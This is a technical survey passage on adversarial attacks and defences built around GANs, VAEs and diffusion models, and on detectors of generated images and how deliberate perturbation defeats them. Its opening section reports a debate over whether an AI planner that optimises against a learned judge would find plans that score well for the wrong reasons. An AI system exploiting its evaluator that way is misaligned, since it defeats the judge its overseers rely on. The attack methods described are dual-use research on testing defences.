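A search for the image that a discriminator or classifier scores highest can start from any image. It follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, as PGD does, and nothing keeps it near real photographs. With an undefended network, the result is usually an image that scores high because of the network's errors. The generator also follows the discriminator's gradient, but only during training, when the discriminator keeps changing. If a developer froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the images would probably get worse while their scores rose.

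People who work on AI safety have debated on online forums what this means for AI systems that use a learned judge to choose plans. Some argued that because machine learning can capture something as complicated as a human face without leaving out anything important, perhaps it can capture human values equally well. Critics replied that the realistic faces are samples from a generator, whereas a system that searches for the plan its judge scores highest would find plans that score well for the wrong reasons. They added that a person can spot a bad face at a glance but often can't tell a bad plan from a good one, and that one bad face in a million does no harm.

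The other side answered that nobody makes faces by maximising a face score, and that a planner needn't work that way either. It could sample plausible plans, as a diffusion model samples plausible images, and use the judge only to steer towards good ones. More computing power would then make the plans more realistic, and developers could keep improving the judge alongside the planner. The remaining danger would be a judge too weak to tell good plans from bad ones, which is like getting a perfectly realistic picture of the wrong thing. The critics objected that steering by a judge is still optimisation, and that staying close to typical plans works only by giving up some of the quality one is looking for.

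The image experiments support the critics' narrow technical point, since a fixed, undefended judge fails under direct search. Confining the search to a generator's outputs doesn't fully solve this, since Reznik and colleagues' search with BigGAN still found images on which robust classifiers disagreed. The recognisable images that Fort and Lakshminarayanan got from their network suggest that a more robust judge does help. GAN training already keeps improving the judge, as the proposal recommends, and this works for faces. But there the discriminator has a large supply of real faces to learn from, and image experiments can't settle the two sides' disagreement about whether anyone could supply equally reliable examples of good plans.

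### Attacking the encoder

A plain GAN takes random numbers as input, so an attacker has no image to alter, but some related models do take images. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator during training, which makes the rebuilt images sharper. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, attacked both but concentrated on the VAE-GAN.

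In their scenario, two people share a VAE-GAN and save bandwidth by sending only latent codes. An attacker with a copy of the model puts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and sends the picture's code, but the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, perhaps a request to pay money into the attacker's account.

For an original image x, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

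λ × ‖x′ − x‖ + loss(x′, target)

A larger λ keeps x′ closer to the original. Kos and colleagues tried three losses:

- The classifier attack trains a new classifier on the latent codes and makes it give the wrong label.
- The reconstruction attack compares the rebuilt image with the rebuilt version of a target image.
- The latent attack compares the code of x′ with the code of a target image and ignores the decoder.

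The latent attack took about four minutes for 1,000 MNIST images. The reconstruction attack took about twelve, because it has to run the decoder at every step.

Success is harder to judge than with a classifier, because it depends on the picture that comes out. Kos and colleagues fed each rebuilt image through the encoder a second time and classified the resulting code. They measured the share of images that no longer got their original digit's label and the share that got the attacker's chosen digit. They tested the attacks on MNIST and SVHN, a set of cropped photographs of house numbers. The figures here are averages of the rates they published for each of the 90 pairs of original and target digits.

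| Data and attack on the VAE-GAN | Original digit lost (%) | Chosen digit produced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, classifier attack | 52 | 22 |
| MNIST, reconstruction attack | 95 | 84 |
| MNIST, latent attack | 96 | 76 |
| SVHN, reconstruction attack | 27 | 3 |
| SVHN, latent attack | 82 | 51 |

The classifier attack shows why the second pass is necessary. It fooled the classifier on nearly every MNIST image, but the decoder often rebuilt something other than the target. When the target was a 4, none of the rebuilt images counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. The attack found errors in the added classifier that the decoder didn't share.

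The latent attack's 76% on MNIST is probably too low. Each target was one randomly chosen image of the digit. When the target was the chosen 8, every 0 stayed a 0 and every other digit turned into something that wasn't an 8, as one would expect if the classifier read that 8 as a 0. Without that target, the average is 85%. A second table for the reconstruction attack matches the latent attack's results for all 90 pairs to the last decimal. Kos and colleagues attribute this to the shared target images, but two different losses are unlikely to agree that closely, and a copying mistake seems more likely.

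On SVHN, the reconstruction attack's 27% rate looks like mostly ordinary classifier error, because the rate depends little on the target. Across targets, it lies between 29% and 34% for images of 0 and between 8% and 19% for images of 1. The latent attack did work. Kos and colleagues judged by eye that about 85 of 100 rebuilt images were convincing zeros, against about 5 for the reconstruction attack. But some of the altered inputs had changed visibly. Of the twelve they show, two look like zeros even before the model processes them, and two more could be read either way.

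The third dataset, CelebA, contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Faces have no natural classes, so the results were judged by eye and there is no success rate. Most rebuilt faces resembled the target face, and the reconstruction attack did better here than the latent one. λ was chosen separately for each dataset, and this tuning may explain why the attacks rank differently across datasets. On SVHN, no value tried made the classifier attack work.

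The perturbations were large by current standards. The root mean square change for the latent attack was 0.105 on MNIST, 0.051 on SVHN and 0.088 on CelebA, or about 27/255, 13/255 and 22/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But random noise didn't noticeably change the reconstructed MNIST digits, so size alone doesn't explain the attack's effect. A single untargeted FGSM step against the reconstruction changed the digit in only two of 100 VAE-GAN outputs.

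The attacks exploit the encoder, so they would apply to any model that compresses images into a learned code, with or without a discriminator. The obvious concern is GAN inversion, which searches for the random numbers that would make a given generator reproduce a given photograph, often so that someone can edit the photograph by changing the numbers. If the inversion uses an encoder, an attacker who has the encoder's weights can compute the same kind of gradient that Kos and colleagues used. Experiments from 2017 on digits and small faces are a poor guide to how well an attack would work on photographs at modern resolutions.

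## GANs used to attack and to defend classifiers

GANs have weaknesses, such as fragile discriminators, but people also use them to attack and defend other networks. An attacker can train a generator to perturb images, or search a generator's outputs for images that a classifier mislabels. A defender can use a generator to rebuild a suspicious image before classifying it.

### One pass instead of many steps

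PGD starts afresh on every image and needs the classifier's gradient at each step. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to do the work in a single pass. Their method, AdvGAN, gives the generator G an image x instead of random numbers, and G outputs a perturbation G(x). Training adjusts the generator to minimise

L_adv + α × L_GAN + β × L_hinge

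where α and β set the balance between three losses:

- L_adv is the classifier's loss on x + G(x) for the wrong label that the attacker has chosen.
- L_GAN is the usual GAN objective. A discriminator learns to tell x + G(x) from real images, and the generator learns to fool it.
- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) penalises perturbations with an ℓ2 length above c. If c is 2, a perturbation of length 1.9 costs nothing and one of length 3 costs 1.

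The attacker needs the classifier's weights only while training the generator. After that, AdvGAN perturbs 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately. These times exclude training the generator.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, AdvGAN fooled a Wide ResNet-34 on 99.3% of the images. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, it succeeded 98.3% of the time, but only 91.1% without the discriminator. This improvement is surprising, because requiring the images to look real should make it harder for the generator to fool the classifier. Perhaps the discriminator makes training more stable.

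To attack a victim whose weights are secret, Xiao and colleagues trained a local copy on the victim's outputs and then trained the generator to fool the copy. This fooled a ResNet-32 on only 10.3% of CIFAR-10 images. The rate rose to 78.5% when they alternated between training the two, each time retraining the copy on the victim's outputs for the generator's latest images. A copy trained only on ordinary images evidently predicts poorly how the victim classifies perturbed ones. The copy is a surrogate, much like the substitutes of Papernot and colleagues, and the examples have to transfer from it to the victim, although Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as not depending on transfer.

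AdvGAN was less successful against adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues trained generators on undefended networks and tested the resulting images on adversarially trained versions of the same networks. Against a ResNet-32 trained on iterated attacks, AdvGAN succeeded on 29.5% of the images, FGSM on 22.8% and the optimisation attack on 21.4%. All three rates were lower against weaker forms of adversarial training, so the rates for this ResNet-32 probably include many images it would have misclassified without an attack.

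With full access to a public, adversarially trained MNIST network, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.9%, while PGD with the same kind of loss left it at 93.8%. So a generator can find some perturbations that a standard attack misses.

Xiao and colleagues also asked people which looked more realistic, a photograph or its altered version. For 100 photographs altered by at most 0.01 of the brightness range, about 2.6/255, people chose the altered version 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. Xiao and colleagues didn't test other attacks at the same small limit, so the discriminator may have contributed little to this result.

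### Generators in the 2026 benchmark

Seven attacks in the 2026 transfer benchmark train or use a generative model. The best of them, LTP, trains its generator to change the surrogate's internal features as much as possible. GE-AdvGAN, which builds on AdvGAN, uses image transformations to augment the generator's training.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | ViT (%) | AT (%) | DiffPure (%) | Average of all 13 systems (%) |
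|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.6 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 41.1 | 26.0 | 75.1 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1 | 90.1 | 18.1 | 41.2 | 45.3 | 52.2 |
| DiffAttack | 92.3 | 51.3 | 30.7 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 48.2 |

LTP fools the undefended convolutional networks almost every time, but it fools ViT less often. On the adversarially trained network (AT), it does little better than the weakest attack in the benchmark.

It isn't clear which surrogates these attacks used. Wang, Ge and colleagues say that they made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 unless they specified otherwise, but five of the seven attacks fool VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, GE-AdvGAN by 22 points. An attack normally works best on the network it was made on, so some of the generators may come from another surrogate. Readers therefore can't tell which result is the white-box one and exclude it from the average, so LTP's 75.1% may not be comparable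 with the 91.2% that OPS reached from ResNet-50.

### Images made from scratch

Adversarial training and most other defences assume that the attacker makes a small change to an existing image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that the classifier labels differently than people do, however the attacker made it.

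The attack uses a trained AC-GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as random numbers z, so an attacker can make it generate a 3. The attacker then keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for a z that minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label, say 8. The second keeps z near its random starting point, since otherwise repeated searches might return the same image. The third uses the AC-GAN's own classifier to check that the image still looks like a 3.

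The generator can produce an image of the wrong class. If it draws an 8 when another digit was intended, a classifier that labels the image an 8 has made no mistake. Song and colleagues therefore had five people label each image and counted an attack as successful only if the majority chose the intended class.

They first attacked two certified defences on MNIST. Such a defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the classifier's answer on a particular image. For perturbations up to 0.1, the proofs limit any attack's success to 35.0% of the images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The new images succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. The proofs still hold, because they cover only small changes to existing images. The percentages include only images that had fooled the classifier, so they measure how often people still recognised the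 digit. People recognised the 1s only about half the time.

Adversarial training did no better. PGD is an untargeted attack in this table, and the search aims at a chosen label.

| Adversarially trained network | PGD success (%) | Success of the GAN search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| ResNet, house numbers (SVHN) | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| ResNet, faces labelled male or female (CelebA) | 20.5 | 91.1 |

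A digit can be recognisable and still look artificial. When people saw a GAN image beside a real MNIST digit, they picked out the artificial one 77% to 78% of the time. They did so 88% to 93% of the time for PGD images with perturbations large enough for the attack to succeed about as often as the GAN attack.

The images transferred badly. Those made against the adversarially trained MNIST network lowered an undefended ResNet's accuracy only from 99.3% to 92.7%. When Song and colleagues also let the search add pixel noise of up to 0.3, accuracy fell to 73.8%. Most of the transfer to that ResNet therefore came from the added noise, which is close to an ordinary perturbation. The search through z seems to have found digits that the attacked network in particular misclassified.

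### Asking people whether the images look real

Later attacks recolour an existing photograph or rework it with a diffusion model. They don't limit how much each pixel can change, so only people can judge whether the changes go unnoticed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks, three of each kind, with 346 participants.

Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test, because a person who can't see a change of hue would make a recolouring attack look better than it is. Six hidden checks identified participants who weren't paying attention.

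Unlike in most such studies, an attack passed Fazlija and colleagues' test only if the ratings showed that the averages for real and altered images lay within 0.2 points of each other. Finding no significant difference was not enough, because a small study may have too few ratings to detect one. In the first experiment, real photographs averaged 0.921, so altered ones needed an average between about 0.72 and 1.12, with enough certainty to rule out a larger gap. None of the six attacks passed.

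The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, chosen because it forces an attacker to make larger changes. The same attacks might be harder to spot if they only had to fool an undefended network. Participants also knew that some images were modified and looked for signs of it, unlike someone scrolling past a photograph. Still, the result shows that using a modern generative model is not enough reason to call an unrestricted attack invisible. One of the six attacks, DiffAttack, was designed to hide its changes.

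### Defense-GAN

A defender can use a generator in the opposite way. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, rebuilt each image before classifying it:

1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on clean images.
2. When an image x arrives, choose random numbers z and generate G(z).
3. Adjust z by gradient descent for 200 steps to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖₂², the squared distance between the two images.
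4. Repeat this from ten random starting points and keep the closest result.
5. Classify that result instead of x.

For example, the generator has learned to draw digits but not adversarial perturbations, so the nearest image it can make to the input should show the same digit without the perturbation. The classifier needs no changes, and the defender doesn't have to know which attack to expect.

The search takes 2,000 steps per image. If it stops too early, it copies the digit poorly, and if it runs too long, it starts to reproduce the perturbation as well.

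Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Across three white-box attacks on MNIST, the defended classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy. These are the averages under FGSM at ε = 0.3. In the black-box tests, the attacker made the adversarial examples using a substitute network.

| Data and attack | Accuracy without defence (%) | Accuracy with Defense-GAN (%) |
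|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box | 15.2 | 97.8 |
| MNIST, black-box | 50.0 | 91.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box | 10.6 | 82.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box | 34.6 | 49.1 |

Without the defence, the white-box attack does more damage than the black-box attack, as expected. With Defense-GAN, the black-box attack does more damage, as it did in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST tests of adversarial training. The white-box attack evidently missed some adversarial examples, and the true white-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST can't be above 49.1%.

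Samangouei and colleagues counted it as an advantage that an attacker has to work backwards through all 200 steps of the search to compute a gradient through the defence. They reported that more steps made the defence more robust against gradient-based attacks.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference, including Defense-GAN, and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They use the term for gradient masking that results from the defence's own design. They distinguish three kinds and give a way to overcome each.

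Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence isn't differentiable. JPEG compression rounds numbers, for example, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. If g is such a step and f the classifier, the attacker runs f(g(x)) as usual but pretends on the way back that g had changed nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works when g(x) stays close to x, as it must for a defence to keep clean images recognisable. When g(x) is not close to x, the attacker can substitute a smooth function that resembles g.

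Some defences change the image or network at random, which makes the gradients stochastic. The gradient from a single draw is misleading, so the attacker averages over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Zhang and colleagues used EOT against the CrossMax defence.

Long chains of computation, such as Defense-GAN's search, can make gradients vanish or explode. Here the attacker avoids the chain by searching only among images that the defence should leave unchanged.

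Athalye and colleagues kept to the budget that each defence's authors had chosen.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as strings of 0s and 1s) | 50 | 0 |
| Image transformations, best version | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend (cleans images with a generative model) | 46 | 9 |
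| Defense-GAN, MNIST | 92–99 | 55 |

The new attacks did not undermine PGD-based adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Adding thermometer encoding lowered accuracy to 30%, apparently because the network had trained against a weaker attack designed for the encoding.

### Half of Defense-GAN's images survive

Defense-GAN was the one obfuscating defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. Their first attack asked whether the generator itself can produce adversarial examples. It looked for numbers z that minimise

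‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c × loss(G(z))

where the loss term rewards a wrong label. The result is close to the original digit and lies among the generator's outputs, so a perfect search would return it unchanged. The attacker only has to compute a gradient through the generator once, not through 200 steps. This found an adversarial example every time, with an average ℓ2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the unprotected classifier.

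Those images failed against the real defence because Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and usually returns a slightly different image, which the classifier classifies correctly. Some protection therefore comes from the search's inaccuracy, and none from the principle behind the defence. A more accurate search would make this first attack work better.

The second attack applied BPDA to the actual search and reduced accuracy to 55%, with ℓ2 changes of up to about 4. (This is a 45% success rate, though one passage of the paper gives 50%.) Athalye and colleagues tested only MNIST, because nobody had claimed that Defense-GAN was secure on CIFAR-10. The 55% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since another attack might reduce it further.

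Song and colleagues' images may offer another way past Defense-GAN. They also come from a generator, so they may contain no perturbation to remove. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) makes this point about adversarial examples from generative models in general. An attacker might still need a generator similar to the defender's.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye and colleagues conclude from these cases mainly that a defence needs testing against an adaptive attack. The attacker knows the finished defence in full, designs the attack around it and is limited only by the stated conditions, such as the perturbation budget. If the designers then change the defence, they have to start the test again.

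*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows this effect in defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about it and 8.3% against attackers who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but both drops are far larger than the uncertainty.

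Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed because of a bad gradient:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient found none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

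Defense-GAN's published results showed both the second and third signs. In the original tests, an attack with no fixed limit on how much it could change an image fooled the most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of the images. An attacker without a limit could replace a 3 with an 8, so a working attack would succeed on every image. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence works, but checking for them takes little effort.

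Slowing an attack down doesn't make a classifier more robust. If each adversarial example takes ten seconds to make instead of one, the classifier is no safer against an attacker who is willing to wait.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced Defense-GAN. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes what the picture shows.

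The noise alone doesn't erase the perturbation, so the defence depends on the diffusion model replacing it with something more natural. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 of the brightness range, more than twelve times a perturbation of 4/255. The noise hides the perturbation on any one pixel, but over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. The noise in that one direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a network can still respond to the pattern. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that purifiers usually weaken or redirect a perturbation and seldom restore the clean image.

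The DiffPure paper reports that the method clearly beat earlier defences under AutoAttack and other strong attacks in tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and images of faces, with ResNets among the classifiers. It also reports that purification is too slow for real-time use and can't correct colour changes. The second limit seems to leave DiffPure open to attacks that recolour a photograph, as three of those in SCOOTER do.

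DiffPure is also random and passes the image through a long chain of steps, features that made earlier defences hard to test. Storing every intermediate image to compute the gradient takes a great deal of memory, so the developers used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient without storing the whole chain. They described the result as the full gradient, but *NADD* (2026) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) both point out that it is only approximate. A poor approximation weakens the attack and makes the defence look better.

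BPDA doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that a diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably, so computing the gradient as if it changed nothing gives a bad result. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a BPDA attack that used a separate network to approximate the purifier. Accuracy under attack was 69% on 100 images, higher than with no attack, so the attack failed and the 69% is not evidence of robustness.

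Researchers have therefore built attacks specifically for diffusion purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name, addresses the memory use, the randomness and the unstable gradients together. The MEFA framework computes exact gradients with memory use that doesn't grow with the number of steps, and averages them over the random noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a thorough re-evaluation found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness these models add.

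Transfer attacks also cast doubt on the early results. They need no gradient through the purifier, and one of them, OPS, got past DiffPure on most of the images in the 2026 benchmark.

The second attack in *Keep It Real* was more successful but needed much more computation. After 100 PGD steps, only nine of 64 images (14.1%) still counted as correctly classified. The defence was apparently a weakened version with just nine diffusion steps. A random purifier also makes occasional mistakes on images it otherwise gets right, so some of the failures may be due to chance. The attack ran on two large graphics processors for two days, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image. That is too much for many published evaluations but feasible for a determined attacker with one image to alter.

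## A ResNet-50 trained to recognise GAN images

Defense-GAN and DiffPure use a generative model to protect a classifier. In image forensics, a classifier predicts whether a picture came from a camera or a generative model. A GAN's discriminator does a similar job during training, but the generator is trained to fool it. A separate detector has an advantage because the generator was never trained against it.

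In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images from one GAN and tested it on images from ten other generators.

### Training on one generator

Wang and colleagues used ProGAN, which has a separate trained model for each category of object. They chose 20 categories, such as cats, buses and sofas. Each supplied 18,000 generated images and 18,000 of ProGAN's training photographs, for a total of 720,000 images. They retrained a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, to distinguish the generated images from the photographs.

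During training, each image had a 50% chance of random blurring and, separately, a 50% chance of JPEG compression at a random quality. A second version of the detector used 10% for both. The test images received neither treatment.

Results are in average precision, which depends only on how the detector ranks images from most to least likely to be generated. The precision at each generated image is the share of images up to and including it that are generated, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If the order is generated, generated, photograph, generated, photograph, photograph, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 92%. A perfect ranking gets 100% and a random one about 50%.

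| Generator | Average precision, no blur or JPEG (%) | Average precision, 50% version (%) | Average precision, 10% version (%) | Accuracy, 10% version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 87.1 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| CRN | 93.5 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 86.3 |
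| IMLE | 90.3 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 86.2 |
| SITD (brightens dark photographs) | 96.2 | 92.7 | 97.2 | 90.3 |
| SAN (enlarges photographs) | 93.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 98.2 | 66.3 | 89.0 | 53.5 |

The first five are GANs, and so is CycleGAN, the closest relative of GauGAN in the list. CRN and IMLE generate street scenes without a discriminator. The 10% version also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after Wang and colleagues wrote the first version of the paper.

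The paper describes blur and compression as critical for generalisation. That holds for GauGAN and BigGAN, but using both raises the mean over all eleven generators, including ProGAN, only from 90.1% to 90.8% in the 50% version and to 92.6% in the 10% version. JPEG alone does best, at 93.0%, while blur alone lowers the mean to 84.4%. The harm from blur is clearest for SAN, because its output differs from a real photograph only in the finest detail, which the network learns to ignore when trained on blurred images.

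The last column shows weaker results because it measures accuracy at a fixed threshold, which a working detector needs. With the threshold learned on ProGAN, accuracy on BigGAN images is 70.2%, compared with an average precision of 84.5%, and accuracy on SAN images is about chance.

Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. A detector trained on 72,000 images from two categories had a mean average precision of 81.3%. One trained on the same number of images from all 20 categories, a tenth of the full set, reached 87.8%.

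### Traces of upsampling

All eleven generators build a large image from smaller arrays of numbers. The enlarging step, called upsampling, can leave a regular trace, which may be why a detector trained on ProGAN also recognises StyleGAN images.

One common upsampling method puts a zero after every value, and the next convolutional layer fills the gaps. A flat grey row 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. If the layer weights each value by 1 and its two neighbours by 0.5, the row comes out flat again. With neighbour weights of 0.4, it comes out as 5, 4, 5, 4, which leaves a faint alternating pattern at the finest scale the image can hold.

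The Fourier transform makes this general. It describes a row of N values x(n) as a sum of waves, where the strength of wave k is

X(k) = sum over n of x(n) × e^(−2πikn/N)

After the zeros go in, the row has 2N values, and the original ones sit at the even positions 2n. The new spectrum is therefore

Y(k) = sum over n of x(n) × e^(−2πik(2n)/(2N)) = X(k)

But k now runs up to 2N − 1, and X repeats every N steps, so Y contains the old spectrum twice. The second copy puts the picture's coarse content among the fine detail, and later layers have to remove it. Any remnant appears as regular dots or lines in the finished image's spectrum.

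In *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019), Zhang, Karaman and Chang identified these copies and trained a detector on spectra instead of pixels. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) also looks for GAN images in the frequency domain. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, both common methods of upsampling can distort the spectrum.

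Traces like these can generalise because they come from a building block of the generator rather than from the picture's content. Wang and colleagues found that their detector's scores were largely unrelated to how realistic an image looked, with only a weak relationship for BigGAN and StarGAN. They also trained a detector on copies of photographs, made by fitting new weights in ProGAN's generator architecture to each photograph. It scored 100% on StarGAN and 98.2% on CRN, so the architecture alone leaves traces that some other generators share. But the detector was useless on StyleGAN (52.3%) and GauGAN (49.0%).

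The ResNet-50 must also use regularities other than the visible dots, though none of these papers identifies them. Wang and colleagues found relatively few dots in ProGAN's images, the only generated images in the detector's training set. The detector also kept a perfect score on ProGAN after heavy blurring, which removes fine detail. In the same tests, one of Zhang and colleagues' spectrum detectors scored 100% on CycleGAN and StarGAN but 75.6% on ProGAN and 61.0% on GauGAN.

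Such cues, whatever they are, resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, because they help a network predict the label but people hardly notice them.

### A change of generator

Diffusion models overtook GANs soon afterwards. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) ran the 50% version of the detector on images from two diffusion models and from an open copy of DALL-E, which builds an image piece by piece.

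| Generator | Photographs labelled correctly (%) | Generated images caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6 | 62.9 |
| GauGAN | 99.4 | 59.1 |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6 | 3.1 |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1 | 4.7 |
| DALL-E (open copy) | 99.6 | 4.9 |

The detector classified nearly every image as a photograph. Ojha and colleagues' explanation is that the network learned to detect ProGAN's traces, so "real" became a "sink class" for any image without them, whether it came from a camera or a diffusion model. The average spectra of StarGAN and CycleGAN images show a regular pattern that is missing from the spectra of images from the two diffusion models.

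Even when Ojha and colleagues used the test images to pick the best threshold, the ResNet-50 trained on GAN images reached only 63.2% accuracy on latent diffusion images and 60.1% on DALL-E images. A network trained on latent diffusion images also generalised poorly to GAN images, with a mean average precision of 60.2%.

I would not conclude from this that ProGAN's images contain nothing useful for spotting diffusion.

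A ResNet-50 cut off after its first group of layers, which can only respond to small patches, was trained on the same ProGAN images and reached 79.1% accuracy on latent diffusion. The full network learned an easier cue from those training images instead of the patch-level cues that transferred.

As a remedy, Ojha and colleagues froze the weights of CLIP, a transformer trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and trained only a single linear layer on its output. Trained on ProGAN images alone, this classifier reached 94.2% accuracy on latent diffusion and 86.8% on DALL-E, but only 70.0% on guided diffusion. Freezing the weights accounted for the improvement, since training the whole CLIP transformer on the same images gave 50.7% on latent diffusion.

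### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, published detectors reported accuracies above 95%, but *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) found that existing methods struggled on a more realistic collection of images. Images from the next year's generators were even harder to detect. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and matched them with an equal number of photographs.

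A published version of Wang and colleagues' detector labelled 96.2% of the photographs correctly but detected only 9.4% of the generated images. Its training data may have included images from an early diffusion model as well as ProGAN, which would make this failure more serious. Most of the 14 other published detectors also had accuracy near 50%, and three of them detected at most 0.2% of the generated images. Ojha and colleagues' detector instead labelled about half of each class correctly, much as random guessing would.

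Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the new images, roughly 240 generated images per generator. The old ResNet-50 recipe's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 84.8%. Only three of the 16 other detectors did better, the best being Ding and colleagues' own at 88.5%, while the frozen CLIP features reached 78.5%. The ResNet-50's earlier low accuracy was evidently not due to its architecture.

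That test used the same 26 generators as the retraining. On two outside collections, the retrained ResNet-50 scored lower than the best detector. It scored 66.1% against 69.8% on DailyBench, and 68.0% against 68.3% on a set from the benchmark introduced in *Fleet* (2026). The ResNet-50 also labelled more than half of the photographs in DailyBench as generated.

False alarms matter a great deal when most pictures are real. At its best, the retrained ResNet-50 catches 86.6% of generated images and wrongly flags 16.9% of photographs. If one picture in a hundred is generated, it flags about 87 generated images and 1,673 photographs out of 10,000 pictures, so only about one in 20 flagged pictures is generated.

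*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims. It used 600 generated or edited images and 638 photographs. Ten visual detectors had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on the two classes) between 50.5% and 66.6%. One of them averaged 95.0% on eight older benchmarks but scored 60.6% on this one.

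Another cause is that some of the 600 images are photographs with a small edit, so most of the picture came from a camera. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 edits, and in 17 of those pairs most of the systems they tested accepted both versions as real. General-purpose models that handle text and images did better, with a balanced accuracy of up to 79.2% after Yu and colleagues cropped away surrounding text. Before the cropping, these models caught an average of 12.8 percentage points more of the 126 generated or edited images that needed it, partly by reading captions and watermarks.

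### Deliberate perturbation

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) measured how well Wang and colleagues' detector works when someone deliberately alters a generated image. They report the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen photograph. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

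Without an attack, the detector's AUC was about 0.96. An attack with full access to the detector reduced the AUC to 0.0005 while changing no pixel value by more than 1/255, and an attack without access reduced it to 0.22. Both figures are far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the detector usually rated the altered images as more real than actual photographs. The detector from "Leveraging Frequency Analysis" caught 99% of ProGAN images before an attack with full access to it, and none afterward.

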